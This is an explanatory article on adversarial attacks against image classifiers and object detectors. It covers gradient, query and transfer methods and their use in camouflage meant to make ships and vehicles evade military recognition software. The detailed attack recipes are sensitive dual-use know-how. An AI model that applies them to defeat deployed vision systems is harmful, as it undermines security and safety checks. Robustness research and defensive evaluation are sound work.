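# White-box and black-box adversarial attacks on image classifiers, and the problem of transfer in camouflage design

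## What is an adversarial attack on an image classifier, and what can the attacker know?

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns a label for it, such as "panda" or "frigate". Nearly all current classifiers are neural networks, whose behaviour depends on many numerical weights adjusted by training on labelled pictures. An adversarial attack is a deliberate change to the picture, or to the surface of an object in it, that makes the network return a wrong label. The altered picture is called an adversarial example. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) uses the field's standard illustration, in which someone alters a photograph of a panda so slightly that a person cannot see the difference, but the network no longer returns "panda".

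An attacker's options depend largely on what he knows about the classifier. A white-box attacker has access to the network itself and can calculate which changes to an image are most likely to make the network misclassify it. A black-box attacker cannot see the network's internal workings. Someone who paints a ship or a truck so that an enemy's software mislabels it is nearly always a black-box attacker, and he is at a further disadvantage because he has to apply the paint before he encounters the classifier.

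### From pixels to a label

A classifier receives a greyscale image of 1,000 by 700 pixels as a list of 700,000 brightness values, usually scaled to run from 0 to 1. The list passes through a series of layers, each of which multiplies its inputs by weights, adds up the products and applies a simple non-linear step. The last layer produces one raw score per class. The softmax function converts these scores into confidences that add up to 1, and the class with the highest confidence becomes the label. *Investigating robustness of adversarial camouflage (AC) for naval vessels* (Løkken, Aurdal and colleagues, 2020), a study from the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment, used ship classifiers with only two classes, civilian and military, which split the confidence between them, for instance 0.03 and 0.97.

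Training needs a measure of how wrong an answer is, called the loss. The usual choice, cross-entropy, is the negative logarithm of the confidence in the correct class. If the network classifies a frigate as "military" with a confidence of 0.97, the loss is about 0.03. At a confidence of 0.5 the loss is about 0.69, and at 0.03 it is about 3.5.

The gradient of the loss is a list of slopes, one for each number that feeds into the loss. Each slope is how steeply the loss would rise if that number went up a little. During training, software computes the slopes for the weights and shifts the weights so that the loss falls. An attacker keeps the weights fixed, computes the slopes for the pixels, and shifts the pixels so that the loss rises. Both calculations use the same arithmetic and require knowing the weights.

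A detector has a harder task than a classifier because it must find the objects in a scene as well as label them. *Adversarial AI image perturbation attack invariant to object scale and type*, a 2024 paper by van Lier, den Hollander and Kuijf from the Dutch research organisation TNO, describes an attack on a detector called YOLOv3. YOLOv3 outputs a set of boxes, each with coordinates, an objectness score (the probability that the box contains any object) and a class probability. An attacker therefore has more outputs to target than with a classifier, and can make boxes disappear, add boxes where there is no object, move boxes or change their labels.

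### Adversarial examples, budgets and patches

Write *x* for the original image, *y* for its correct label, *f* for the classifier and *L* for the loss. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, describe the attacker's task as a search for an altered image *x′* that solves

maximise *L*(*f*(*x′*), *y*) subject to ‖*x′* − *x*‖ ≤ ε

The attack succeeds if the classifier had the original right, *f*(*x*) = *y*, and gets the altered image wrong, *f*(*x′*) ≠ *y*.

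The limit ε is the perturbation budget. In most work it caps the change to any single pixel (the L∞ norm), though some authors cap the overall size of the change instead. Wang and colleagues set ε at 16/255. Image files usually store brightness in 256 steps, so each pixel can change by at most 16 steps, about 6% of the range. The Dutch group tried budgets from 4/255 to 11/255 and chose 8/255 after looking at the results. A larger budget makes the attack stronger but easier for a human operator to notice.

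Budgets like these suit an attacker who tampers with an image file or a camera feed, but they are poorly suited to painting a physical object, because a difference of a few brightness steps is unlikely to survive distance, weather and a mediocre camera. Most physical attacks use a patch, a pattern confined to one area where the pixels may change freely. NIST (2025), the US standards body, gives as examples a printed pair of spectacle frames that misleads face recognition and black and white stickers on road signs. The Norwegian frigate patterns are also patches, each inside an area of the ship that the researchers marked by hand. Adversarial camouflage applies the same idea to an object's surface and may cover the whole object. The Dutch group uses "patch" differently, for an overlay that covers the full video frame and stays within a budget.

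An untargeted attack seeks any wrong label by maximising the loss for the correct one. A targeted attack seeks a particular wrong label by minimising the loss for that label. The distinction disappears when there are only two classes, such as military and civilian ships, but matters a great deal when there are a thousand. An untargeted attack is usually enough for a camouflage designer, but the results can overstate the protection it gives, because a battle tank classified as an "armoured personnel carrier" counts as a success even though its crew is no safer.

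Research on the subject in its present form began in December 2013, when Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues coined the term "adversarial examples" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They looked for the smallest change to an image that would make a network give it a chosen wrong label. In their best-known examples, the network AlexNet labelled photographs correctly, then labelled them all "ostrich" after changes that are hard to see. About half of their handwritten digits were still classified correctly under random noise so heavy that people could hardly read them, but none were after calculated changes roughly a sixteenth as strong. Some of the altered images also fooled networks that had not been used to make them. NIST traces forerunners back to 1988 and to work on spam filters in 2004, and credits Biggio and colleagues with independently discovering the gradient method in 2013.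 *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) stressed that simple linear classifiers have the same weakness, which was evidence against a cause specific to deep networks.

### What the attacker holds and what he can compute

The target model is the model an attack is meant to fool in use. An attacker who doesn't have it can instead optimise a pattern against a surrogate model, to which they have full access. If the pattern also fools the target model, it has transferred.

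| Level of knowledge | What the attacker holds | What he can compute |
|---|---|---|
| White box | The target model in full, including its weights | The exact gradient for every pixel, and a pattern fitted to this very model, which he can test before use |
| Grey box | Partial knowledge, such as the architecture or the training data but not both | Exact gradients on a surrogate that resembles the target model in the part he knows |
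| Black box with scores | No internals, but he can submit images and receive confidences | An estimate of the gradient, from the way the confidences shift between one submitted image and the next |
| Black box with labels only | No internals, but he can submit images and receive the winning label | The points at which the label flips, and from many of these a small change that works |
| No access | Neither the internals nor any answers | Gradients on surrogates alone, with no means of checking whether the pattern transfers |

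The rows simplify a finer scheme from *SoK*, in which Suya, Suri and colleagues (2023) sorted 164 published attacks by what each assumes about the attacker. They separate services that return confidences for every class from those that return only the top few, as many commercial services do. A face-recognition gate that returns only "match" or "no match" falls in the labels-only row. Their example for the bottom row is a malware author who cannot test his program against the victim's scanner, which they rate as the hardest setting.

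They also treat the attacker's data as a separate matter, which a single scale of access cannot show. An attacker with no access to the target model may still have its training images, a large collection of vaguely similar ones, or nothing useful. Most research on transfer has assumed the easier case, where the surrogate was trained on the same data as the target model or on very similar data. Much of that work is grey-box by the Norwegian group's definition. Suya and colleagues found hardly any attacks designed for someone with plenty of data that only partly resembles the target model's, and they consider this perhaps the most relevant case in practice. Camouflage designers are in this position, because they can collect thousands of photographs of tanks but cannot get the enemy's training set.

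Van Lier and colleagues list four ways an attacker could get white-box access to a military system: an insider, theft over a network, reverse engineering of captured hardware, and the use of open-source models by the system's builders. They think a successful attack of this kind is generally improbable, given the layers of security, but would have severe consequences. According to NIST, the main reason for white-box studies is to test a system against the worst case. The HEART library's documentation page *White- vs. Black-Box Attacks* adds that even a white-box attack can fail. For camouflage, a white-box figure is best read as a rough ceiling, the result to expect if the enemy happened to field exactly the model the designer optimised against.

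### Several meanings of "black box"

Authors disagree on what "black-box" means, and this affects how their numbers should be read. Løkken and colleagues call any attack on an unknown classifier black-box, whether or not the attacker can query it. For van Lier and colleagues, a black-box attacker submits inputs and learns from the outputs. *Physical Adversarial Attack meets Computer Vision* (2022) and *Beyond Vulnerabilities* (2025) describe the attacker in much the same way. Taken literally, this definition excludes a designer who can never submit an image. *Adversarial Machine Learning in Image Classification* (2020) leans the opposite way and describes a black-box attacker who has neither access to the classifier nor knowledge of it, and who relies on transfer.

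Benchmark papers tend to use the term "black-box" broadly. Wang and colleagues count three kinds of black-box attack, based on scores, labels and transfer. NIST lists transfer among the black-box methods in one passage and under a separate heading in another.

The term "grey box" is used even less consistently. *Physical Adversarial Attacks For Camera-based Smart Systems* (2023) uses it as another name for transfer attacks. *Physical Adversarial Attack meets Computer Vision* uses it for an attacker who knows the model's structure and can also query it. NIST includes an attacker who has the weights but not the training data. But the weights are enough to calculate the gradient for a given image and label, and many authors would call this attacker white-box.

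A "black-box success rate" may describe an attacker who queried the target model many times or one who never queried it. In one comparison, Suya and colleagues allowed each attack up to 100,000 queries. Camouflage painted on a hull has to work without any queries to the target model.

From here on, "black-box attack" is used in its wide sense, to mean any attack on a target model whose internals the attacker doesn't know. It is a query attack if the attacker submits inputs to the target and learns from its outputs, and a transfer attack if he relies only on surrogate models. "Grey-box" keeps the Norwegian meaning. An attack is white-box if the attacker has the target's weights, whatever else he lacks.

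### Measuring success

The standard measure of an attack on a classifier is the attack success rate, the share of attacked images that the target model gets wrong. This can be badly misleading because classifiers also make mistakes on unaltered images. If a model mislabels 20% of clean images, an attack that has no effect will still have a success rate of 20%.

The original 2013 paper shows why error rates on adversarial images need to be compared with error rates on clean ones. Szegedy and colleagues made adversarial digits using one network and tested them on others. A deliberately crude linear classifier got 21.1% of one set wrong, and a small neural network got 20.3% of another set wrong. But the linear classifier already misread 21.2% of its clean training images, while the neural network misread none. The attack therefore caused practically all of the neural network's errors, but may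 have added few or none to the linear classifier's.

The same problem probably affects newer tables. The success-rate formula in Wang and colleagues counts every wrong label, and one of their target models had undergone adversarial training, which means training on attacked images so that the model resists them. Two attacks that scored 36.5% and 57.9% on an ordinary network scored 39.7% and 40.6% on this one. The much stronger attack barely raised the rate on this model, which suggests a minimum error rate that doesn't depend on the attack. All but one of the targeted attacks scored 0.3% or less on the same model. The most likely explanation is that the model mislabels about two images in five with no attack at all, though this is inferred from the pattern of results, not measured.

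The remedy is to attack only images that the target model labels correctly, so that its existing errors don't count as successful attacks. Suya and colleagues note that the attacks in their survey implicitly do this. If the test includes other images, the model's error rate on unaltered images has to be reported with the attack's success rate.

Detectors need a different measure, because there is no single label per image to check. Evaluators match the predicted boxes with the true ones. Van Lier and colleagues accept a match when the two boxes overlap on at least half of the total area they cover. Precision is the share of predicted boxes that are correct, and recall is the share of real objects that the detector found. Lowering the confidence threshold raises recall and usually lowers precision. Average precision (AP) summarises this trade-off as a number between 0 and 1, and mean average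 precision (mAP) is the mean of AP over all classes. A successful attack lowers mAP. Van Lier and colleagues optimised a white-box overlay only on vehicles 1,500 metres away, and it cut the median mAP at other distances by more than 95%.

A drop in mAP, like a success rate, needs a baseline, and clean images alone are not enough because almost any odd pattern may disturb a detector somewhat. The Dutch group therefore also tested random noise of the same strength and a shuffled version of its own overlay. Before their attack, the Norwegian researchers similarly pasted pieces of cruise ships and then a checkerboard into the marked area of each frigate, and every classifier still confidently labelled the ships as military. Camouflage trials need such controls more than most, since an unusual paint scheme makes a vehicle look less like the training images whether or not anyone has optimised it.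 Trials must also report recall separately to show whether the camouflage hid the vehicle, because mAP falls both when a detector misses vehicles and when it draws boxes around things that are not there.

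## How is a pattern made when the classifier is fully known?

The attacker can use the target model's weights to compute a slope for every pixel. He must then choose how much to change each pixel and how often to recompute the slopes, which change as the image changes.

### One step along the gradient

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which comes from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, moves every pixel once and by the full budget:

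*x′* = *x* + ε · sign(∇ₓ*L*(*f*(*x*), *y*))

Here ∇ₓ*L* is the list of slopes of the loss with respect to the pixels. The sign function keeps only whether each slope is positive or negative. A pixel becomes brighter by ε if brightening it raises the loss, and darker by ε if brightening it lowers the loss. Steepness makes no difference, because the budget caps each pixel separately and the attacker gains nothing by changing a pixel by less than ε. For a targeted attack, the attacker uses the loss for the label he wants and subtracts the step instead of adding it.

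The calculation takes one forward and one backward pass through the network. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) reports that the well-known panda photograph was classified as "panda" with 57.7% confidence before the step and as "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence after it. The step could change each pixel value by at most 0.007, about one brightness step out of 256.

A linear classifier shows how such small changes add up. It multiplies each input by a weight and adds the products to get a score. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has three values per pixel, so it supplies 150,528 inputs. Suppose that the weights have an average size of 0.001, some positive and some negative, and that ε is 8/255, or about 0.031. If the attacker moves every input in the direction of its weight's sign, all the contributions point the same way, and the score shifts by

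ε × average weight × number of inputs = 0.0314 × 0.001 × 150,528 ≈ 4.7

If he tosses a coin for each sign instead, most of the contributions cancel. The shift is zero on average, and its typical size grows only with the square root of the number of inputs. If the weights are equal in size, the typical shift is 0.0314 × 0.001 × √150,528, or about 0.012.

Knowing the signs therefore multiplies the effect by about 388. In a classifier with two classes, a confidence of 0.97 in "military" corresponds to a score of about 3.5. The aligned change lowers the score to about −1.2 and the confidence to 0.22, while randomly chosen signs leave the confidence at 0.97. To match the aligned change with random noise, the attacker would have to shift each pixel by about twelve times the full range from black to white. An attacker who gets only 60% of the signs right still moves the score by about 0.94, which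 is a fifth of the full effect but nearly eighty times the random one. This is why a surrogate that only roughly resembles the target model can still be useful.

For a linear classifier, FGSM finds the most damaging change the budget allows. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* reports a linear model that confused handwritten 3s and 7s in 1.6% of cases. When FGSM altered the images with ε at 0.25, a quarter of the brightness range, the model's error rate rose to 99%.

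Researchers dispute how far this carries over to deep networks. Many networks consist of a very large number of linear pieces joined at kinks. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found that the path from an image to its FGSM version crosses more of these pieces than a path in a random direction, and concluded that the linear explanation of adversarial examples is false. But *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) had found that the raw score of the wrong class rises almost in a straight line between an image and its adversarial version, with a correlation above 0.9. Both findings can hold, because the score can bend slightly at many kinks and still rise in a nearly straight line. The linear sum therefore explains fairly well why the attack works, but because of the kinks, one set of slopes may be unreliable for a long step.

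### Many small steps

Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, measured how much FGSM's single long step limits the attacker. They attacked Inception v3, a standard classifier, on 50,000 photographs from ImageNet, the usual benchmark collection. FGSM halved the classifier's accuracy even at the smallest budgets. Raising the budget to 32 brightness levels brought almost no further gain, and beyond that the noise began to make the picture unrecognizable to people too.

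The remedy is to take small steps and recompute the slopes after each one:

*x*ₜ₊₁ = Π( *x*ₜ + α · sign(∇ₓ*L*(*f*(*x*ₜ), *y*)) )

The step size α is much smaller than ε. If a step takes a pixel more than ε from its original value, the projection Π moves it back to the edge of the allowed range. Kurakin and colleagues started from the original image, changed each pixel by one brightness level per step and took 20 steps for a budget of 16 levels. They called this the basic iterative method, and most later authors call it I-FGSM. In the 2026 benchmark by Wang and colleagues, FGSM fooled the ResNet-50 it was computed on with 49.2% of the images, while I-FGSM with ten steps and the same budget fooled it with 99.6%.

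Kurakin and colleagues also ran a targeted version, because untargeted attacks on ImageNet often only change the label to a similar one, such as another breed of sled dog. Their target was the label to which the network assigned the lowest probability, which produced mistakes such as a dog labelled "airplane".

Projected gradient descent (PGD) uses the same loop but starts from a random point within the budget, and the attacker can repeat it from many such points and keep the best result. Restarting helps because any method that climbs the loss this way can stop at a minor peak and miss a higher one nearby. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, tested how serious this problem is by starting PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The runs ended at peaks that were far apart but nearly equal in height.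 They conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone will do much better than PGD. They could not rule out isolated higher peaks, and their images were handwritten digits and very small photographs, so the conjecture has less support for the large images that a military camera produces.

### Searching for the smallest change

FGSM and PGD fix the budget and push the loss as high as it will go. Carlini and Wagner fix the outcome, a chosen wrong label *t*, and look for the smallest change δ that produces it:

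minimise ‖δ‖² subject to *C*(*x* + δ) = *t* and 0 ≤ *x* + δ ≤ 1

*C* stands for the label the network returns, and ‖δ‖² adds up the squared changes to all pixels. The discoverers of adversarial examples had posed much the same problem in 2013. It is hard to solve directly because a label flips all at once, so it has no slope for the software to follow. Carlini and Wagner replace the condition on the label with a margin computed from the raw scores *Z*:

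*g*(*x′*) = max( highest *Z* among the other classes − *Z* of class *t*, −κ )

The margin is positive while some other class is ahead of *t*, and falls to zero when *t* draws level. The number κ sets how far ahead *t* must be before the optimiser stops trying to widen the lead. The attack then minimises a single sum:

‖δ‖² + *c* · *g*(*x* + δ)

The constant *c* balances the two aims. If it is too small, the optimiser barely changes the image and the label stays correct, while a value that is too large changes the label but alters the image more than necessary. The software runs a binary search for a small *c* that still works, with 20 rounds of up to 10,000 optimisation steps each. It keeps brightness values between 0 and 1 by writing each pixel as ½(tanh *w* + 1) and adjusting *w* freely. Vakanski (2020) notes in the lecture slides *Evasion Attacks against Machine Learning Models* that the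 sum only approximates the original problem, so the result is a small change that works but is not guaranteed to be the smallest.

Using raw scores made the attack more effective. Carlini and Wagner compared seven versions of the loss on handwritten digits, with target labels chosen at random. Three versions that measured the shortfall in softmax confidence found an adversarial example in only 44% to 55% of cases, because confidence in a wrong label barely changes near a clean image. Cross-entropy always succeeded but needed about a quarter more change to the image than the loss based on the margin between raw scores. With the margin loss, they made Inception v3 mislabel photographs by changing only the last binary digit of each brightness value.

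A minimal change is of little use on a hull or a truck, because it leaves the image just across the boundary between two labels, where a shadow or some dirt may push it back. κ is more useful to a camouflage designer, since a higher value moves the image further past that boundary, though it also makes the change more visible. Vakanski adds that examples made with a high κ transfer better.

### One pattern for many views

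In the attacks described so far, the attacker alters one image and gives the file directly to the classifier. Camouflage has to work in photographs that nobody has taken yet. Kurakin and colleagues printed their adversarial images and photographed them with a phone held roughly straight in front of the page. A large share still fooled the classifier, but Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017) point out in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* that patterns made this way often stop working when the angle and distance change.

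One way to make a pattern reusable is to optimise it over many images at once. Shafahi, Najibi and colleagues (2018), in *Universal Adversarial Training*, computed a single perturbation that they could add to any ImageNet photograph, and it cut the accuracy of several networks to below 20%. But Athalye and colleagues found in preliminary experiments that such universal perturbations do not withstand rotation or rescaling any better than ordinary ones, so the optimisation must also include these changes of view.

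Athalye and colleagues call their solution expectation over transformation. The attacker chooses a range *T* of things that may happen between the object and the classifier, such as a turn, a change of distance, dimmer light or camera noise. He then maximises the average log-probability of the wanted label over random draws *t* from that range:

maximise E[ log *P*(wanted label | *t*(*x′*)) ], with *t* drawn from *T*

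At each step, the software draws a batch of transformations and applies each one to the current pattern. It then computes the slopes through each transformed picture and moves the pattern along their average. Every transformation must be differentiable, meaning the software can calculate how a small change in the pattern alters the final picture.

Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Patch*, combined this with the average over images. Their patch *p* maximises

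E[ log *P*(wanted label | *A*(*p*, *x*, *l*, *t*)) ]

where *A* transforms the patch by *t* and pastes it into image *x* at position *l*. The average runs over random images, positions, rotations and scales, and lighting can enter as one more random transformation. A designer who only wants the correct label to disappear can maximise the loss for that label instead. *ImageNet-Patch* (2022) uses the same recipe but computes the scores of several networks at each step.

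Brown and colleagues photographed a banana on a table, and the network VGG16 classified the image as "banana" with 97% confidence. When they placed the patch, printed as a sticker, beside the banana, the network returned "toaster" with 99% confidence. As a control, they pasted pictures of a real toaster into test images, and these were much less effective than the patch at the same size. The patch remained largely effective when they made it resemble a tie-dye pattern, which is encouraging for camouflage that may also have to avoid suspicion from people.

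Because a vehicle is not flat, its paint looks different from every side. Athalye and colleagues dealt with this by treating the rendering of a 3D model as the transformation. For a given pose and lighting, each pixel of the rendered picture is a weighted sum of pixels in the object's surface pattern, plus a constant, so the slopes can be carried back from the picture to the pattern. The group allowed any rotation of the object, varied the brightness from half to double, and added random colour errors to allow for an inaccurate printer. They then printed a turtle and a baseball and took 100 photographs of each. The classifier labelled the turtle "rifle", the chosen target, in 82% of the photographs and gave another wrong label in 16%. It labelled the baseball "espresso" in 59% and gave another wrong label in 31%. It labelled unaltered prints correctly every time.

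The pattern is reliable only within the range of conditions the designer chose. In the turtle experiment, the simulated camera distance varied by a fifth, from 2.5 to 3.0 units. Athalye and colleagues give no guarantee outside the chosen range, and they report that a wider range generally requires a more conspicuous change. A drone may see a truck from almost any height and angle, in dust or snow, so the designer of the truck's camouflage has to make one surface work in far more conditions. The Dutch overlay still worked at distances it was not optimised for, which suggests that a pattern can have some robustness beyond its chosen range, but the overlay did not have to work as paint.

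### Training a generator

Instead of adjusting the pixels of one pattern, a designer can train a second neural network, a generator, to produce patterns. *Learning Universal Adversarial Perturbations with Generative Models* (2017) and *Generative Adversarial Perturbations* (2017) describe versions of this method. In the notation used so far, with a generator *G* whose weights are φ, the training problem is

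choose φ to maximise E[ *L*(*f*(clip(*x* + *G*(*z*))), *y*) ]

The generator turns its input *z*, a list of random numbers, into a pattern. The software scales the pattern to the permitted strength, adds it to a training image and clips the result to valid brightness values. The classifier *f* then labels the altered image. The software calculates the slopes of the loss backwards through the classifier and the altered image to the generator, and uses them to adjust the generator's weights, leaving the classifier's unchanged. After many rounds with different images, the generator's output fools the classifier on most of them. For camouflage, the designer replaces the addition with the pasting step *A* from the patch objective. The Norwegian researchers trained generators to fill the marked areas of their frigates.

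The procedure resembles a generative adversarial network, a method for producing realistic pictures in which two networks learn. Here the classifier is fixed and only the generator learns, so the generator needs to find only that classifier's weaknesses.

One advantage of a generator is that each new *z* can yield a different pattern. *Universal Adversarial Perturbations* (2020), a survey, describes this as learning a whole distribution of patterns and says it makes transfer easier. A navy could in principle train one generator and paint every ship differently. But all the patterns exploit weaknesses in the same frozen classifier, so they may all fail if the enemy's model doesn't share those weaknesses.

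### A ceiling for the designer and a stress test for the defender

White-box success limits what transfer can achieve, because both methods must choose from the same set of patterns, those that fit on the hull and that the designer can paint. One pattern in this set fools a given target model most often, and a pattern made on a surrogate cannot do better against that target. The designer can search for the best pattern directly if he has the target's weights, but otherwise he can find it only by luck.

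The argument concerns the best possible pattern, which a weak attack may not come close to. The FGSM images that fooled Wang and colleagues' ResNet-50 in 49.2% of cases fooled VGG-16 in 54.6%. Some of the difference may reflect VGG-16's own mistakes on clean images, but an FGSM result is still not a ceiling. A designer who wants one should use PGD with restarts or the Carlini-Wagner attack. The ceiling also applies to one model only. A pattern that fools the designer's own classifier in 80% of views could fool a more fragile enemy classifier more often.

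A defender faces the problem from the other side. Mądry and colleagues write it as a contest in which training chooses the weights θ and the attacker chooses the change δ within an allowed set *S*:

min over θ of E[ max over δ in *S* of *L*(θ, *x* + δ, *y*) ]

The inner maximum is a white-box attack. If the loss stays low even at that maximum, no permitted change can do much harm, whatever the attacker knows. Tests with weaker attacks do not give this assurance. Mądry and colleagues trained a network on attacked images, and it labelled 87.3% of clean test photographs correctly. Its accuracy fell only to 86.0% on adversarial images made on an ordinarily trained copy, but to 64.2% on images made on a copy with the same protective training, and to 50.0% under a white-box attack with the same number of steps. A defender who had tested only with the ordinary copy would have thought the network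 almost immune.

An attack can fail because it is poorly designed, even when the network is not robust. Defensive distillation is the standard example. This defence trains a second network on the softened confidences of a first one, and early tests showed that it cut the success rate of known attacks from 95% to 0.5%. Carlini and Wagner then found adversarial examples for every image they tried on the protected networks. A successful attack sets an upper limit on a network's robustness, because it proves that a change of that size can fool the network. Proving a minimum level of robustness is much harder, and the proofs available at the time relied on approximations.

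A strong white-box attack nearly always succeeds when the size of the change to the image is not capped, so the success rate reveals little. *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2018) reports 100% success for I-FGSM and Carlini-Wagner on all 11 networks it tests, and compares the networks by the average size of the change instead. The equivalent measure for a patch is its area, so Brown and colleagues tested theirs at a series of sizes, with 400 images for each.

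## How do black-box attackers work, and why is transfer usually the only route for camouflage?

An attacker without the target model's weights cannot compute its gradients, but may still be able to estimate them by changing the image slightly, submitting it again and observing how the output changes.

### Measuring slopes from confidences

The most direct method changes one pixel value at a time. Let *F* be the quantity the attacker wants to raise, such as the confidence in a wrong label, and let *e*ᵢ be a picture that is zero everywhere except at value *i*. For a small *h*, the slope at that value is roughly

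( *F*(*x* + *h* · *e*ᵢ) − *F*(*x* − *h* · *e*ᵢ) ) / 2*h*

Estimating the slope for each colour value requires two queries. Inception v3 uses images of 299 by 299 pixels with three colour values per pixel, so estimating one full gradient takes 536,406 queries, and an iterative attack needs a new gradient at every step.

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *ZOO*, made this practical by measuring the slopes for only 128 values in each round and updating only those values. The attack also works on a coarse pattern of 32 by 32 pixels and enlarges it to full size, which cuts the number of values from 268,203 to 3,072. In an untargeted test on 150 photographs, it fooled Inception v3 in 88.9% of cases. The white-box Carlini-Wagner attack succeeded in 100%, with changes about a third as large. Each photograph took *ZOO* up to 1,500 rounds, or about 384,000 queries. A deliberately hard targeted attack,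 which relabelled a bagel as a grand piano, first succeeded after about 3.9 million queries.

Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018), in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*, changed all the pixels at once instead. Their method, natural evolution strategies (NES), adds a faint pattern of random noise to the picture and submits it, then subtracts the same noise and submits the picture again. If the confidence in the wanted label is higher with the noise added, the noise points at least partly in a useful direction. The software repeats this with other noise patterns and weights each pattern by the result:

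gradient ≈ (1/σ*n*) · Σ δᵢ · *F*(*x* + σδᵢ)

Here δᵢ is a noise pattern, σ its strength and *n* the number of queries per estimate, set at 50. The estimate then replaces the true gradient in PGD. The attack succeeded on 99.2% of 1,000 ImageNet photographs, with randomly chosen target labels and a budget of 0.05, and took a median of 11,550 queries.

Fifty queries are very few for a picture with 268,203 values. If all the slopes are about equally steep, a rough calculation suggests that each estimate has the right sign for about 50.3% of the values, barely better than chance. But the errors differ from step to step and largely cancel, while the small correct part adds up over the roughly 230 steps of a typical attack.

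The Square Attack (2020) uses no gradients. It recolours a randomly placed square block and keeps the change only if the confidences move towards a misclassification. In a comparison by Suya and colleagues, it succeeded every time, using an average of 2,317 queries.

### Working from labels alone

An attacker who sees only the classifier's label can learn from small changes to a picture only near the decision boundary, where they can flip the label. The Boundary Attack, which Brendel, Rauber and Bethge published in 2018, therefore starts from a picture that already gets the wrong label, such as a photograph of the target class. Ilyas and colleagues describe the attack as alternating between steps along the boundary, which preserve the wrong label, and steps towards the picture the attacker wants to disguise. *Methods and Examples*, a textbook chapter from eCampusOntario, describes it as a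 random walk with rejection, in which the software proposes a random step and discards it if the wrong label disappears.

HopSkipJump (2020) is less haphazard. It starts with a picture on the boundary, submits many slightly noisy copies of it, and records which ones get the wrong label. It then reverses the sign of the noise patterns that got the right label and averages all the patterns to estimate which direction leads away from the correct label. It takes a step that way, then moves back towards the original picture until it reaches the boundary again.

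Ilyas and colleagues tested how much harder an attack becomes when the attacker sees less of the network's output, using the same network and the same budget. When the attacker saw only the top label and its confidence, the median rose from 11,550 queries to 49,624, and the success rate fell to 93.6%. When the attacker saw only the top label, the attack estimated the network's confidence from the share of noisy copies of the image that received the target label. It succeeded on 90% of 100 images, with a median of 2.7 million queries. One commercial service charged about $2.40 per thousand queries at the time, so this attack would have cost roughly $6,500 per image.

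Later methods have narrowed this gap but not closed it. Suya and colleagues report that with a limit of 10,000 queries, the best label-only attack succeeds about 20% of the time, while attacks with access to every class's confidence score succeed nearly always.

Query attacks also work on commercial systems whose full list of labels is secret. Ilyas and colleagues attacked Google Cloud Vision, which returned a varying number of labels with scores that did not add up to 1. They began with a photograph of a dog and changed it step by step to look more like a photograph of skiers, while keeping "dog" among the returned labels. The final picture looked like the skiers, but the service still labelled it "dog".

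However, a defender may notice thousands of nearly identical pictures. *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (2019) tested a defence that looks for sequences of similar queries. The attackers transformed their queries to make them look less alike, but each attack still set off at least a hundred detections on average.

### Training a copy on the target's answers

Papernot and colleagues developed another approach in 2016 and 2017, which uses queries to build a better surrogate model. As eCampusOntario describes it, the attacker collects a few pictures of the kind the target classifies, such as digits, and gets the target's labels for them. He trains his own network on these labels. He then makes new pictures by shifting the existing ones in the directions that most change his network's output, gets the target's labels for those as well, and trains again. After several rounds,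 he attacks his own network with FGSM or a similar white-box method and submits the results to the target. His network needs to reproduce the target's decision boundaries, but it does not have to be as accurate.

Papernot and colleagues fooled classifiers hosted by Google, Amazon and MetaMind this way. Ilyas and colleagues point out that customers train the Google service with their own data, and that Papernot's group had trained it on small collections such as handwritten digits. We can therefore infer little from this result about a large model that a company has trained on its own photographs.

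Chen and colleagues tested the method on small images and gave the copy the same architecture as the target, which favours the attacker. On handwritten digits, untargeted attacks from the copy succeeded in at most 40.6% of cases and targeted ones in at most 26.7%, while attacks that measured the slopes directly succeeded in at least 98.9%. They did not try the method on Inception v3, because a copy of that size would need an enormous number of labelled pictures. Newer techniques can copy a classifier without starting pictures, but Suya and colleagues cite one that uses at least 4 million queries on models for very small photographs.

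### What answers and data are worth

Even a few queries help an attacker who already has good surrogates. Suya and colleagues made adversarial examples on four surrogate models, submitted them to the target, and ran the Square Attack only on those that failed. The average number of queries fell from 2,317 to 117 because many of the examples had already transferred.

Suya and colleagues found that transfer attacks reached 100% success on the surrogate almost at once, while success on the target was still low. Running one targeted attack longer raised its success rate on the target from under 20% to nearly 80%. But against an adversarially trained target, success peaked after about ten iterations, even though the loss on the surrogate kept rising. The attacker therefore couldn't tell from the surrogate alone when to stop.

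An attacker who can't get answers from the target model can partly make up for this with data similar to the target's training data. He need not collect the data himself, because he can download a pretrained model whose makers used similar images. Suya and colleagues report that success can fall considerably when the surrogate's data does not resemble the target's. They found only one attack that produced working examples without queries, related data or a pretrained model.

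### The camouflage designer's position

Camouflage belongs in what Chen and colleagues call the "no-box" setting, where the attacker cannot query the target and research concentrates on transfer.

Even if the designer of a truck's camouflage could learn an enemy drone's confidence after every flight, the NES attack would need 11,550 trials, which would take nearly 32 years at one repainting a day. The measurements would also be useless, because NES works with noise of about a quarter of one brightness step, and a cloud or a slightly different camera angle changes the picture far more than that.

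Labels are no easier to obtain. At best, the designer learns whether something struck the vehicle, which doesn't reliably show how the classifier labeled it. The drone may have missed because of wind or jamming, or a human operator may have chosen the target without software. A boundary attack needs to know which side of the boundary each small change falls on, and a few ambiguous field reports can't provide that.

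Without the target's answers, the designer has to train any copy on his own photographs and labels. That copy is a surrogate, so he is still relying on a transfer attack, which depends on the two models sharing weaknesses. Benchmark tests show that models often do to some degree, but the rates vary widely.

| | Digital attacker with query access | Camouflage designer |
|---|---|---|
| What he alters | Pixel values in a file | Paint or fabric, which the opponent's camera then records |
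| Feedback | A label or confidences after each query | None, or ambiguous reports after the event |
| Number of attempts | Hundreds to millions | One scheme and perhaps a few revisions |
| What one pattern must cover | Often a single picture | Every likely angle, distance, light and season |
| After a failure | He adjusts the picture and submits it again | He may lose the vehicle without learning why |
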